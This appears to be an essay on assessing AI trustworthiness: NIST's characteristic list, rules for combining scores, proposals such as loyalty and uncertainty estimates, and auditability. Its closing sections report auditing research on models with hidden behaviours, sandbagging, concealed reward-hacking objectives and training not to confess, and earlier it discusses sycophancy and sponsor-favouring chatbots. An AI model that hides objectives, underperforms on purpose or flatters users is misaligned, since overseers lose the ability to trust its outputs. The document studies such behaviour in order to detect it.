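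NIST's latest effort is narrower. In July, NIST (2026) published a road map for its AI Technology Evaluation, a platform where outside organisations can submit models or test data. NIST keeps the data hidden so that developers can't train models on the answers, and it will publish each score with its uncertainty. The platform started with results from a single model, and NIST aims to have hundreds of tests in the long term.

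According to NIST's *AITE Overview*, the first three tests are:

- interpreting measurements from quantum dots, tiny semiconductor structures that hold single electrons (641 trials, scored by mean squared error);
- checking variants in the human genome (10,000 trials, scored by average error rate);
- recognising public safety events in images (3,000 trials, scored by a detection cost function, which weights missed events and false alarms).

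Each metric suits its task, but nobody could sensibly add the three together. All three measure performance, so a model could do well on every test and still leak private data. NIST's *FAQs* warn readers not to expect similar results on new data and tasks, although NIST hopes that some generalisation will be possible once there are many more tests. Hiding the test data protects against cheating, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the questions cover the subject.

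### Scores that move in opposite directions

An experiment in *More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024) suggests that the characteristics don't all rise and fall together. If they did, it would hardly matter how they were combined. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers adjust a language model towards answers that people prefer. Li and colleagues first trained four small models, with up to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to imitate preferred answers from a public collection of about 100,000 comparisons. They then applied two common methods of preference training separately to each model. They tested the models before and after, mostly with material from DecodingTrust.

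| Characteristic | Test | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | Recognising 983 morally wrong actions as wrong | Failures fell by 31% |
| Stereotyping | Responding to 1,152 stereotyped statements | Agreement rose by 150% |
| Truthfulness | Answering 817 multiple-choice questions | Accuracy fell by 25% |
| Privacy | Keeping personal information secret after a user asks for this | Leaks rose by 12% |
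| Toxicity | Continuing about 1,200 sentences likely to provoke abuse | Almost none |

Imitating the preferred answers caused most of the increase in stereotyping and most of the loss of truthfulness. The extra privacy leaks came mainly from the later stage. Li and colleagues suggest that the training made models more inclined to agree with users and do what they asked, even when they made a prejudiced claim or asked for a secret.

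A model could also get worse at the stereotyping test and better at the ethics test simply by becoming more inclined to say "yes", without any change in its prejudices or its grasp of ethics. In the stereotyping test, a model does badly by answering "yes" when asked whether it agrees. Every action in the ethics test is wrong, so a model does well by answering "yes" when asked whether the action is immoral. Adding harmless actions to the ethics test would help to test this explanation, because a model that says "yes" to everything would get those wrong.

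The privacy test also has doubtful content validity. The same user supplies the information, asks the model to keep it secret and then asks for it back. A hospital is more concerned that the model might reveal one patient's records to another patient.

Li and colleagues expected larger models to show similar trends, partly because earlier work had found that size alone didn't make models more trustworthy on these measures. Nobody seems to have directly repeated the experiment on current models, and developers now train models in more varied ways, so the percentages are poor evidence about today's chatbots. The experiment still shows that a developer can't assume a gain on one test will bring gains on the others.

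### Averages and weakest links

The five changes in the table aren't in comparable units, so averaging them would be misleading. On the ethics test, failures fell from 56.8% to about 39%, which is 31% fewer. Measured by successes, the same change is a rise from about 43% to 61%, or roughly 40% more, so a developer could improve the average just by counting successes instead of failures.

Even if somebody solved this problem and scored every characteristic from 0 to 1, the overall result would still depend on the rule for combining the scores. For example, triage model C scores 0.95 for accuracy, 0.95 for privacy and 0.40 for fairness, while model D scores 0.70 for each.

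| Rule | Model C | Model D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.77 | 0.70 | C |
| Geometric mean (cube root of the product) | 0.71 | 0.70 | C, narrowly |
| Average with half the weight on fairness | 0.68 | 0.70 | D, narrowly |
| Minimum | 0.40 | 0.70 | D |

An average lets a high score on one characteristic make up for a low score on another. In the simple average, model C's high scores for accuracy and privacy outweigh its low score for fairness. The minimum depends only on the lowest score, so model C's minimum would still be 0.40 even if its accuracy rose to 1.00.

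NIST's chapter on trustworthiness can be read as supporting both rules. A supplier of model C could quote its description of creating trustworthy AI as "balancing each of these characteristics" according to the context, since balancing normally means accepting less of one thing for more of another. A supplier of model D could quote its statement that trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics", which suggests the minimum instead. Allowing trade-offs only above some acceptable level would reconcile the two.

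Using the lowest score as the overall score requires no weights, but it still requires comparable scales. The triage model catches 99% of heart attacks in men and 91% in women. Its fairness score is 0.92 if fairness is defined as 1 minus the difference between the detection rates, but 0.11 if it is defined as the lower miss rate divided by the higher one (1% divided by 9%). If the model scores 0.60 for privacy, its weakest characteristic is privacy under the first definition and fairness under the second, so the choice of definition determines which one the developer should work on first.

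The length of the list affects the result too. Accuracy, robustness and reliability share one of NIST's seven entries, so together they would count for 14% of an equally weighted average. In TS 5723 they are three of 15 entries and would count for 20%. Someone could therefore make accuracy matter less by adding entries about other things. Under the minimum rule, a new entry can lower a system's score but can't raise it.

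Mehrotra and colleagues conclude that there is no single correct way to put the characteristics on a common scale. No experiment could reveal the true trustworthiness of a system with a given level of accuracy and explainability. They don't reject composite scores altogether, but they want developers to explain how they chose, ranked and combined the characteristics. This would help, but a buyer who disagreed with the weights would still need the separate scores.

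### Separate scores with minimum levels

A better approach is to report the scores side by side and set a minimum for each characteristic that matters in the intended use. For the triage model, the hospital might require 0.90 for accuracy, 0.80 for privacy and 0.60 for fairness. Model C then fails on fairness, and model D fails on accuracy and privacy, so the hospital should buy neither. Ranking the models by a single score could not lead to this conclusion, because a ranking always puts one model first.

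Separate scores also make it easier to see when improving one characteristic worsens another. NIST gives the example of privacy techniques that reduce accuracy when data are scarce, which can then affect fairness. If a hospital adds random noise to its records to prevent anyone from identifying patients, the model may become worse at recognising illness in a small ethnic group, because it has few cases to learn from. A profile with separate figures for each group would show both the better privacy and the worse detection, while a single score might not change.

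NIST asks organisations to resolve such trade-offs transparently and justifiably. Publishing minimum levels before testing is one way to do this. Patients and regulators can object to a minimum of 0.60 for fairness, whereas few people would notice a weight of 0.2 inside a formula. Publishing the levels first also stops a supplier from choosing the rule after seeing which one favours its product.

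With a minimum level, a model just above the line passes and one just below it fails, even when the difference between them is smaller than the measurement error. The hospital can reduce this problem by requiring the lower end of the confidence interval to exceed the minimum. The triage model that caught 1,972 of 2,000 heart attacks has a detection rate of 98.6%, with an interval from about 98.1% to 99.1%, so it meets the 98% requirement. If it had caught 493 of 500, the rate would be the same, but the interval would start at about 97.6% and the hospital would need more cases.

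Suppliers may also aim only for the minimum, and several systems might pass. The hospital then has to weigh the remaining differences, and can reasonably trade one characteristic against another. It may prefer a model that catches many more heart attacks but has slightly lower privacy, as long as its privacy is still acceptable.

A single number makes sense when the measurements it combines share a unit, as the harm scores of models A and B do, but privacy and fairness don't share one. A hospital could put a price on each, but the total wouldn't show which patients are harmed for the sake of the improvement, because the patients whose records leak are often not the ones who gain from better detection.

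## Whether to close, extend or open the list

A hospital that sets a minimum level for each characteristic protects its patients only against the failures its list covers. In 2021 NIST asked the public whether its list was missing anything important. Some respondents were content with the list, some wanted to add characteristics, and others thought one fixed list couldn't suit every use.

### Three answers to NIST's question

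ITI came closest to closing the list, calling the characteristics "fairly comprehensive" and suggesting no others. But when NIST asked separately about principles, ITI wanted to add inclusiveness, cybersecurity and privacy, although NIST already listed the last two as characteristics. Montgomery and Rossi (2021), in *IBM Response to NIST RFI*, similarly proposed robustness as a principle, although it was already a characteristic. They argued that a system too vulnerable to attack also puts transparency, fairness and accountability at risk. That is a good reason to take robustness seriously, but not to list it as both a principle and a characteristic.

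A better argument for a closed list is that it helps buyers compare products, because every supplier reports on the same seven characteristics. If each supplier chose its own, a hospital might learn about the privacy of one model and the robustness of another.

Others wanted to extend the list. In its *Response to the request for Information*, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks and benefits of technology, asked for generality and loyalty. Barrett and colleagues at Berkeley suggested an "assessment of generality" and proposed sustainability and inclusivity as principles. LaMacchia, Lopresti and Wright (2021), in *Computing Community Consortium (CCC) Response to National Institute of Standards and Technology*, asked NIST to consider the quality of the knowledge sources developers use to build AI systems and how easily people can manipulate those systems. They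 also proposed several principles, including beneficence and respect for human dignity.

A third group wanted to open the list. Travers, in *Comments on the 2nd draft of the NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, pointed out that a system doesn't always need every characteristic, and that some desirable ones may not have been stated yet. Travers wanted organisations to identify the characteristics each application requires and, where these have a clear order of priority, use it to guide trade-offs. Security engineers already prioritise confidentiality, integrity and availability in this way. In an emergency department, for example, availability may come first, because locking a nurse out of a triage model after three wrong passwords protects patient records but can delay care.

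Somebody still has to choose, and NIST notes that a developer may see the characteristics differently from the organisation that deploys the system.

Dzombak and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon proposed a more structured way to open the list. They sorted NIST's characteristics into four broader groups:

- performance: accuracy;
- deployment: reliability, robustness, safety and resilience;
- adversarial: security, privacy and harmful outcomes from misuse;
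- usability: explainability, interpretability and the mitigation of harmful bias.

An assessor would start from a group, such as performance, and ask what it means for the system at hand. For example, someone testing software that finds objects in images would usually report mean average precision instead of accuracy. This measure reflects both how many of the objects the software finds and how many of its detections are correct.

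The groups separate ordinary conditions from hostile ones, which the single word "robustness" doesn't. But some characteristics are in odd groups. Bias is hardly a usability problem, since a triage model that ranks one ethnic group too low isn't hard to use. Privacy loss doesn't require an adversary either, since a hospital can expose its patients' data through carelessness. Broad headings are also risky because a supplier could fill the deployment section with reliability results and never mention safety.

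NIST sorted the characteristics into classes in March 2022 but dropped the classes in its second draft that August. Davis Wright Tremaine counted this among the most significant changes in the second draft, which did not rank any of the seven characteristics above the others. NIST's classes were based largely on who could control and measure each item, unlike Carnegie Mellon's four groups, so NIST's dropping them is only weak evidence against those groups.

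### A test for new entries

A list of characteristics helps people decide how to spend limited time on testing. A new entry is worth having if it leads them to discover something important that they would otherwise have missed. This suggests four requirements:

1. No existing entry already covers it.
2. It belongs to the system, not only to the organisation that makes or runs it.
3. Somebody can verify it.
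4. Knowing it would change somebody's decision.

To check whether the list already covers a proposed characteristic, one can imagine a system that does well on all seven of NIST's entries and badly on the new one. If nobody can describe such a system, the new entry only adds work. Montgomery and Rossi might reject this test, since they wanted to mention robustness again for emphasis. But NIST could emphasise an entry without repeating it. Some entries on the current list already overlap, and Travers found the difference between resilience and robustness unclear.

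The requirement that a characteristic belong to the system is the most controversial. It is there because an attribute of the maker can change while the system stays the same. If a careful company sells its triage model to a careless one, the model detects as many heart attacks the next day, but the new owner manages it less carefully. People who hold the institutional view would reject the requirement, because they think much of what needs assessing is the organisation. Sheh and Geappen (2021), in *Response to NIST Request for Information on the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, write that accountability reflects as much on the regulatory infrastructure and cultural norms around AI as on the system. NIST's list includes accountability, so it doesn't meet the requirement, since only people and organisations can be accountable.

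These critics are right that organisations matter, but assessing them takes different evidence, such as staffing records and past responses to complaints, so a separate list would be clearer. Whether a characteristic meets the requirement also depends on what counts as part of the system. In *Response to the NIST AI Risk Management Framework*, Sheh, Geappen and Dieteman (2022) want to include automatic guards, backups and human supervisors. Under that definition, the attention of the nurse who rechecks the waiting room is also an attribute of the system.

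The requirement that a characteristic be verifiable comes from the ISO/IEC definition of trustworthiness, and without it a supplier could make promises that nobody can check. The Future of Life Institute would object to a strict version. NIST had said that some aspects of trustworthiness might not be "sufficiently developed" for the first edition, and this subjective standard alarmed the institute. It argued that researchers often identify a problem before anyone knows how often it occurs or how to fix it. Dzombak and colleagues quote the systems thinker Donella Meadows, who advised attending to "what is important, not just what is quantifiable". A weaker requirement avoids most of this objection. Under it, someone must be able to describe evidence that would show a system lacks the characteristic, even if no metric exists yet.

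Information about a characteristic may change a decision made by someone other than the buyer. Sheh and colleagues give the example of financial institutions that use AI to profile potential customers. Some minority groups have responded by setting up financial enterprises for people whom these profiles exclude. A bank may not care whom its system excludes, but the people affected can act on the information. Someone who sees a list as a statement of values would reject the requirement that a characteristic must be able to change someone's decision, and might want human dignity on the list even if it never did so. Such a statement can be valuable, but it doesn't help a tester decide what to do.

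The table applies the test to the main proposals.

| Proposal | Not already covered | Belongs to the system | Verifiable | Changes a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generality | Yes | Yes | Roughly | Yes |
| Loyalty | Yes | Mostly | Yes, if defined narrowly | Yes |
| Uncertainty estimates | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sustainability | Yes | Partly | Yes | For some buyers |
| Inclusivity | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
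| Traceability | Mostly covered | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| Repairability | Yes | Partly | Yes, in a drill | Yes |
| Human control | Partly covered | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Contestability | Partly covered | Hardly | Yes | Yes |

### Generality

A system's generality is the breadth of tasks it can do. The Future of Life Institute argued that more general systems need more thorough training and testing, and that they can make different kinds of unexpected decisions than narrow systems do. Developers of general systems also can't foresee how people will use them. The institute therefore asked NIST not to make its risk assessments depend on knowing a system's use in advance.

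Suppose the hospital replaces its triage model with a general chatbot that also assigns urgency levels. The old model could only return a number from 1 to 5. Staff can ask the chatbot for a drug dose or have it translate for a patient, but a 98.6% detection rate for heart attacks is no evidence that it does either well.

Generality meets all four requirements, at least roughly, but it doesn't belong on the list. Making a system more general doesn't give people more reason to rely on it, as making it more accurate or private does. Being narrow isn't a merit either, because a narrow model can be terrible at its one task. The four requirements are therefore not sufficient, and a characteristic on the list must also make a system more worthy of trust.

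Barrett and colleagues partly avoid this problem by proposing an *assessment* of generality, reasoning that a system deserves less trust if nobody has assessed how general it is. That seems right, but it describes what an assessor has done, not what the system is like. They also suggest a better alternative, that generality could be a factor that affects the existing characteristics, and that highly general systems should be assessed more deeply and more often, over longer time horizons and for uses beyond the intended ones. Ideally, a quick and cheap check would be enough to clear the many narrow systems.

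Montgomery and Rossi point out that this approach is limited because many of the most significant risks depend on how a system is used, and some appear only far downstream of the developer. A general model that a hospital uses to write menus may need less scrutiny than a narrow one that sets insulin doses. A model's generality is therefore a reason to examine more uses, but it doesn't show how dangerous any of them is.

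Lawmakers have since treated generality much as Barrett and colleagues suggested. The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025. If training such a model took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk and places further duties on its provider. This threshold measures computation rather than breadth, but officials can check it more easily than the range of tasks a model can do. NIST covered generative AI in a separate profile rather than adding generality to its list.

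### Loyalty

The Future of Life Institute calls a system loyal to an end user insofar as it "successfully serves or adopts that end user's goals and interests". It considers loyalty most important where AI assists or replaces people with a duty of care, such as doctors, lawyers and financial advisers. A trustworthy system would disclose whom it works for and any conflicts of interest. The institute calls loyalty a characteristic in one comment and a principle in another, which suggests that it didn't find NIST's distinction easy to apply either.

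LaMacchia and colleagues similarly asked NIST to ensure that AI is a trusted adviser that acts on the user's behalf, free from outside manipulation. They admitted that this is hard when systems have such different purposes.

NIST's seven characteristics don't cover loyalty. A financial chatbot could give accurate facts, protect its customers' data, treat every customer alike and give true but incomplete reasons for each recommendation. Yet whenever two funds were equally good, it could recommend the one its owner sells. Transparency might require the owner to disclose this preference, but it wouldn't require the chatbot to stop favoring its owner's funds.

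The triage model illustrates the best objection to putting loyalty on the list. A model loyal to each patient would try to send every one of them to the front of the queue. But it has to serve all the patients, including those who haven't arrived yet, which sometimes means telling a man in pain to wait. The institute replies that loyalty comes in degrees and that a system could be loyal to several parties or follow social norms as well. This is reasonable, but "loyal to several parties to some degree" could describe almost any system.

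A narrower definition would be easier to use. The supplier states whose interests the system serves and in what order, and a tester checks whether the system behaves accordingly. For example, she could give a chatbot descriptions of two equally good loans, A and B, in 1,000 trials. In half of them the chatbot's instructions name lender A as its sponsor, and in the other half lender B. Suppose it recommends loan A in 70% of the trials where A is the sponsor and in 45% of the others:

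effect of sponsorship = 70% − 45% = 25 percentage points

The 95% confidence interval is about 19 to 31 points, so chance can't plausibly explain the difference. If the supplier had declared that the chatbot serves only the customer, it would fail.

Loyalty has become a more practical concern since 2021. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it had made the model excessively flattering, a behaviour known as sycophancy. The company later said that adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training had weakened the signals that kept flattery in check. Sycophancy exposes an ambiguity in the institute's definition. A chatbot that praises a bad business plan may serve the user's wish for encouragement but not his interest in keeping his savings. A test of loyalty would have to distinguish the two, or developers could pass it by making their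 models more agreeable.

Conflicts of interest have become more direct too. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in early 2026 and promised that the ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers. An outsider could check this promise with a paired test like the one above. Such a test wouldn't detect every kind of disloyalty, but the case for including loyalty in the narrow sense on the list is strong.

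### Uncertainty estimates

Englander and Wang (2021), of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, and several colleagues commented that uncertainty estimates should be a key element of any AI model in a safety-critical use. Each estimate accompanies an output and shows how likely that output is to be right. It differs from the confidence intervals in a test report, which show how precisely a tester has measured the model as a whole.

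The estimates are calibrated if they match the results. Among all the patients for whom a triage model reports 90% confidence, it should be right about 90% of the time:

Pr[ correct | stated confidence = c ] = c

Calibration alone isn't enough. For example, two models might each assess 1,000 patients and make 60 mistakes. Model E reports 94% confidence for every patient. Model F reports 99% for 800 patients, of whom it gets 8 wrong, and 74% for the other 200, of whom it gets 52 wrong. Both are perfectly calibrated, but if a doctor has time to recheck only 200 patients, only model F's estimates help the doctor choose which ones.

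| | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94% | 94% |
| Patients the doctor rechecks | 200 at random | The 200 with low confidence |
| Mistakes the doctor can correct | 12 on average | 52 |
| Mistakes that remain | 48 | 8 |

Accuracy alone can't distinguish these models, so NIST's definition of accuracy doesn't fully cover uncertainty estimates. These estimates also meet the other requirements, and a tester can check them with the same file of past cases. They would fit well under "valid and reliable", as a figure the supplier must report next to accuracy.

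The best objection comes from the same comment, which calls a comprehensive method for modelling uncertainty an open research problem. Estimates calibrated on familiar data can fail on unfamiliar data, where users need them most. At the sister hospital, model F might still report 99% confidence when it is right only 90% of the time. The Future of Life Institute wanted NIST to develop the related principle of knowledge limits, from NIST's work on explainable AI. It holds that a system should detect cases it wasn't designed for or can't answer reliably. Sheh and colleagues likewise wanted more emphasis on systems that detect their limits and hand over to a simpler system.

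Chatbots have made the problem harder in one respect. A triage model attaches a probability to each of five levels, but a chatbot may write "I'm fairly sure", which two readers may interpret differently. A tester can ask the chatbot for a percentage, but must still check that percentage against the right answers, as with any other model.

### Sustainability and inclusivity

Barrett and colleagues based their case for sustainability and inclusivity on the OECD's principles, which call for AI that benefits "people and the planet". They pointed to the energy deep learning uses and the resources needed to make its chips, and warned that ever-larger language models were making both problems worse.

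No entry on NIST's list covers environmental sustainability. A data centre's electricity use is easy to measure, but it is unclear whether it has anything to do with trustworthiness. A patient with chest pain has no more reason to rely on a triage model if it runs on solar power. Under the ISO/IEC definition, however, a trustworthy system meets its stakeholders' expectations, and some stakeholders expect low emissions. Whether sustainability belongs on the list therefore depends on how one defines trustworthiness. Those who think trustworthiness is about justified reliance could still want an environmental standard, but would put it in another document.

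Inclusivity is easier to classify because most of it belongs under fairness. ITI, which also wanted it as a principle, described it mainly as a way to manage bias by using representative data and considering inclusivity throughout the design. A comment in Englander and Wang's response criticizes the word as too mild because it suggests an optional extra. According to the comment, a face recognition system that performs poorly on Black faces doesn't meet its requirements, and is really "a *white* facial recognition system". By that argument, much of inclusivity would belong under accuracy, measured separately for each group.

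US policy has since moved in the opposite direction. After the White House's July 2025 instruction to NIST, neither proposal is likely to appear in the revised framework. In the EU, developers of general-purpose models must document their models' known or estimated energy consumption, with an exception for some open-source models.

The revision could also change which characteristics pass the test. Inclusivity now fails because fairness covers it. If NIST removed the fairness entry, a system could do well on everything left on the list and still serve disabled patients badly, so inclusivity would pass.

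### Traceability and repairability

Sheh and Geappen asked NIST to define terms such as traceability, repairability and transparency, because people in different fields used them inconsistently. They did not ask it to add traceability or repairability to the list. Their request about defensibility was more substantial. Defensibility is how well defenders can detect attacks on a system, respond to them and examine them afterwards, and NIST's security entry covers much of this.

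A year later, Sheh and colleagues gave a reason to care about repair, which is that if someone corrupts an AI system, the organisation needs to be able to "track, notify, and roll back decisions" that the system made while corrupted. This matters a great deal for a system that advises on releasing prisoners, but hardly at all for one that sets a shop's prices, which may be out of date by the time anyone investigates.

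A hospital could need this ability too. Suppose a faulty update to the triage model runs from Monday morning until Wednesday noon and assigns levels to 600 patients. Staff would have to take four steps:

1. They establish when the faulty version was running and which patients it ranked.
2. They find the 350 patients to whom it gave level 4 or 5.
3. They run the earlier version on those patients' original data, and it gives nine of them level 1 or 2.
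4. They call the nine patients back, or find them in the waiting room.

The first three steps require traceability, meaning records that link each output to the version and data behind it. Transparency and accountability largely cover traceability. Repairability also requires the hospital to be able to restore an earlier version and correct the consequences. NIST's definition of resilience doesn't include this, so a model that came back online within two minutes would look resilient even if nobody ever found the nine patients.

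Repair may depend mostly on the hospital, and some decisions can't be undone, for example if the patient has died. But repair also depends on whether the product stores its inputs and whether the supplier keeps old versions. A hospital can test these conditions in a drill by running a deliberately faulty version on copies of old records and timing how long staff take to find the affected patients. Repair is technically harder for systems that keep learning in use. Sheh and colleagues note that these may have to unlearn what they picked up, if anyone can tell when the corruption began.

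The logs that the AI Act requires will make tracing easier. A developer whose high-risk system breaks the rules must also correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, but recalling a system doesn't correct the decisions it has already made. In the United States, Sheh has since co-written the plan for NIST's profile on critical infrastructure (Sheh and Stanley 2026, in *Concept Note*). Repair would be a natural subject for that profile, since power grid operators need to restore a safe state as well as find out what went wrong.

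### Human control and contestability

Barrett and colleagues, like NIST, treated human control as part of safety. Dzombak and colleagues expected that managing broad risks would still require human oversight for perhaps another five to ten years. Sheh and colleagues asked NIST to separate two arrangements that the word "control" covers. A nurse who approves every urgency level before it takes effect is *in* the loop, and needs enough time and information to judge each case. A supervisor who watches the monthly results and can switch the model off is *on* the loop, and needs alarms and an off switch.

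The off switch is part of the system, and a tester can measure how quickly it works, but the nurse's attention depends on the hospital. Travers warned that oversight turns into box-ticking if the experts have the wrong knowledge or too little time or reward for the work. The hospital could check for this by inserting 50 wrong urgency levels into a simulated shift and counting how many the nurses correct. If they correct only five, human approval adds little protection.

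Whether control needs its own entry is debatable, since NIST already mentions human intervention under "safe". The best reason to separate control from safety is that people need control most when the safety tests turn out to be wrong. If the two shared a heading, a supplier could argue that good test results make an off switch unnecessary. Both the AI Act and TS 5723 treat them separately.

Contestability is the ability of people affected by a decision to challenge it. Barrett and colleagues asked for complaint and redress mechanisms as part of governance rather than as a characteristic, and most of contestability belongs there. A patient who thinks her urgency level is wrong needs someone to listen to her and the power to get it changed, and software can provide neither. Software can only make a challenge harder, for example by not storing the data behind the urgency level, and traceability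 already covers that.

EU law mainly treats contestability as a right against organisations. Its data protection rules let people contest certain decisions made solely by automated means and obtain human intervention. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can count as such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By similar reasoning, a hospital might not escape these rules by having a nurse click "approve" on every triage level. But a legal complaint takes months, and a patient with chest pain needs a second opinion within minutes, so the hospital would need a faster procedure of its own.

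### The case against a longer list

Several of these proposals have merit, but every new entry leaves fewer resources for measuring the others. Suppose a hospital can pay doctors to review 2,100 cases, and each characteristic needs its own cases. Going from seven characteristics to 14 would cut the cases for each from 300 to 150, and the margin of error for an accuracy rate near 95% would grow from about 2.5 to 3.5 percentage points.

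Adding entries would burden small companies more than large ones. If each new entry cost a supplier $20,000 to assess, five would cost $100,000, which is 10% of revenue for a company with sales of $1 million but 0.01% for one with sales of $1 billion. NIST's framework is voluntary, so a small company could in theory ignore the additions, but Sheh and colleagues expect government agencies, trade bodies and insurers to adopt parts of it and impose them on others.

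A longer list also encourages people to write something under every heading just to complete it. Ten well-phrased paragraphs take less work than one good test, and a reader may find them more impressive. According to Englander and Wang, organisations very often publish "lists of great principles" that end up as little more than public relations. Sheh and colleagues already thought that NIST used "Trustworthy AI" as a catch-all for abstract terms that often conflict, and more terms could make this worse.

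Defenders of a longer list reply that characteristics left off the list go unmeasured. Barrett and colleagues warned that standards with overly narrow criteria may overlook risks, and the Future of Life Institute thought it especially negligent to ignore uncertain risks when the harm could be irreversible and catastrophic. The reply is plausible for companies, because they have little reason to pay for tests that no customer or regulator requests.

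It is less convincing for researchers. Accountability appears on all five of the lists compared earlier, yet Toney-Wails and colleagues found it was the rarest of the terms in research papers, so putting a word on a list evidently doesn't produce a way to measure it. Researchers also measure sycophancy, even though it is on none of those lists.

Entries also vary greatly in how much effort they take to measure. Uncertainty estimates would need almost no new data, because a tester can compare them with the cases already collected to measure accuracy. A paired test for loyalty takes little work once someone has written the questions. A repair drill takes staff away from patients for a day. It therefore makes more sense to judge each proposal by what it would reveal and how much effort it would take than to set a maximum length for the list.

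NIST could keep a short common list, so that buyers can compare products, and add one open question. Each supplier would have to name any other characteristic that matters for the intended use, and either test it or explain why not. The supplier of a financial chatbot would have to mention loyalty, or the omission would be obvious. A small company that predicts the wear on lift cables could answer the question in a sentence.

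## Whether auditability should be a characteristic of its own

Auditability is the degree to which a competent outsider can examine a system and check what people claim about it. It matters whichever characteristics are on the list, because suppliers make claims about their own products and a hospital can seldom check those claims itself.

### How it differs from its neighbours

Transparency means that information about a system is available. Explainability means that someone can explain why the system produced an output, and accountability means that someone is responsible for that output. A system can have all three even if no outsider can check whether the information or the explanation is true.

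Suppose a supplier publishes a 200-page description of its triage model, including the training data and error rates. It also retrains the model every night, overwrites the old version and stores none of the inputs. The model is transparent but hard to audit. If a patient complains in June about the urgency level she got in March, nobody can run the March version on her data or confirm the published error rates.

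Nuclear plants are closed to the public, but the International Atomic Energy Agency employs over 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to examine such sites. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) cites this as a precedent. An AI company could likewise publish almost nothing and still let inspectors examine everything.

Auditability has only a minor place in official lists. The EU's expert group places it under accountability. NIST mentions audits once in its chapter on trustworthiness, noting that explainable systems are easier to document, audit and govern.

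The government contractor KeyLogic came close to asking NIST for auditability, without using the word, in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) Response to Request for Information* (2021). The company asked NIST to give reproducible results a prominent place and to make automatic proof of compliance an official goal. It also predicted that any such framework would inevitably lead to audits and certifications.

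### What an auditor needs

An auditor needs the records that make a system traceable, as well as the developer's notes on how it built and tested the system.

An auditor also needs suppliers to preserve past versions of their systems. KeyLogic points out that some AI projects combine hundreds of models and retune them every week, day or even hour. Most legal claims in the United States can be brought for at least four years, and most cases take two years to reach trial, so a supplier might have to reproduce a decision that is six years old. Being able to do so can also help the supplier, because an old allegation of bias is hard to refute if nobody can reproduce the decision.

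Auditors must also examine the same version of the system that people use. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that a small change, such as relaxing a filter or connecting a new tool, can alter a system's risks even if the model stays the same.

An auditor needs access, which can range from a few queries to unrestricted entry to the company's premises, and independence from the company. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, and want people to wait before moving between an AI company and an audit firm. They also propose standard terms of engagement, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor.

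A developer can meet the other needs by building logs, stored versions and a testing interface into its product, but it cannot build in the auditor's independence, which depends partly on who pays the auditor.

### From queries to documents

Casper and colleagues distinguish four kinds of access. The last column of the table applies them to the triage model.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What she could do |
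|---|---|---|
| Black-box | She sends inputs and reads outputs | Compare the levels for patients who differ only in sex |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an output | See how close a patient came to a different level |
| White-box | The whole model, including its weights (the numbers it learned), and the ability to train it further | Search efficiently for small changes that flip the level |
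| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents and the developer's own test results | Discover that old records understated women's chest pain |

They argue that queries alone aren't enough for a rigorous audit, largely because a system has far too many possible inputs to try. A small calculation illustrates this. Suppose a fault affects a share q of all possible patients, and the auditor tries n patients at random:

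Pr[ she finds the fault ] = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If the fault affects one patient in 100,000, the auditor has only about a 10% chance of finding it with 10,000 random queries, and needs about 300,000 for a 95% chance. That is feasible for a small triage model, which answers almost instantly. But a chatbot accepts a practically unlimited variety of text, and a hidden behaviour triggered by a single odd phrase could go undetected through billions of random queries. Real auditors choose their queries more cleverly, but their success then depends on guessing what kind of fault to look for.

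Queries have other weaknesses. An auditor who sees only the final output can't tell whether the model is harmless or a filter is catching its harmful answers. A developer who knows the test questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying flaw. The auditor also can't rely on a language model's explanations of its answers, because they tend not to match how the model actually reached them.

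With access to the internals, an auditor can sometimes find evidence that a fault is *absent*. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter users by adapting to their politics. An auditor who can only query the chatbot can collect conversations in which it doesn't do this, while one with white-box access can test whether the model internally represents a user as conservative or liberal. If it doesn't, it has no basis for adapting its answers to the user's politics. This is better evidence in principle, but Casper and colleagues concede that the methods for reading a model's internals are imperfect.

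Auditors can learn things from documents and data that they may not learn from the model itself. For example, researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least black-box access, because queries show how the system actually behaves, work for any type of model, and carry less risk for the developer than stronger access does. This is compatible with most of what Casper and colleagues say. The dispute is over when black-box access is enough, which depends on the claim being tested. Queries are suited to testing whether a triage model catches 98% of heart attacks, but not whether a chatbot has no hidden loyalties.

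### Whether more access finds more faults

Some experiments support Casper and colleagues. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that a method that works on a language model's internal activity often found substantial bias where a query-based test showed little. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), a little extra training on a small, fixed set of examples revealed hidden behaviours, even though the auditor didn't know what triggered them. Researchers have yet to compare this second method with other ways of auditing.

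Other researchers have run auditing games, in which one group hides something in a model and another group looks for it. In a 2025 game, Marks and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores by exploiting flaws in how it was graded, and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective. It also cites a game by Taylor and colleagues in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. One would expect queries to fail in such a case, because the model is manipulating its outputs.

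*AuditBench* is the largest test of this kind, and its results cast doubt on the idea that auditors do better with more access. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools, making ten guesses each time. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

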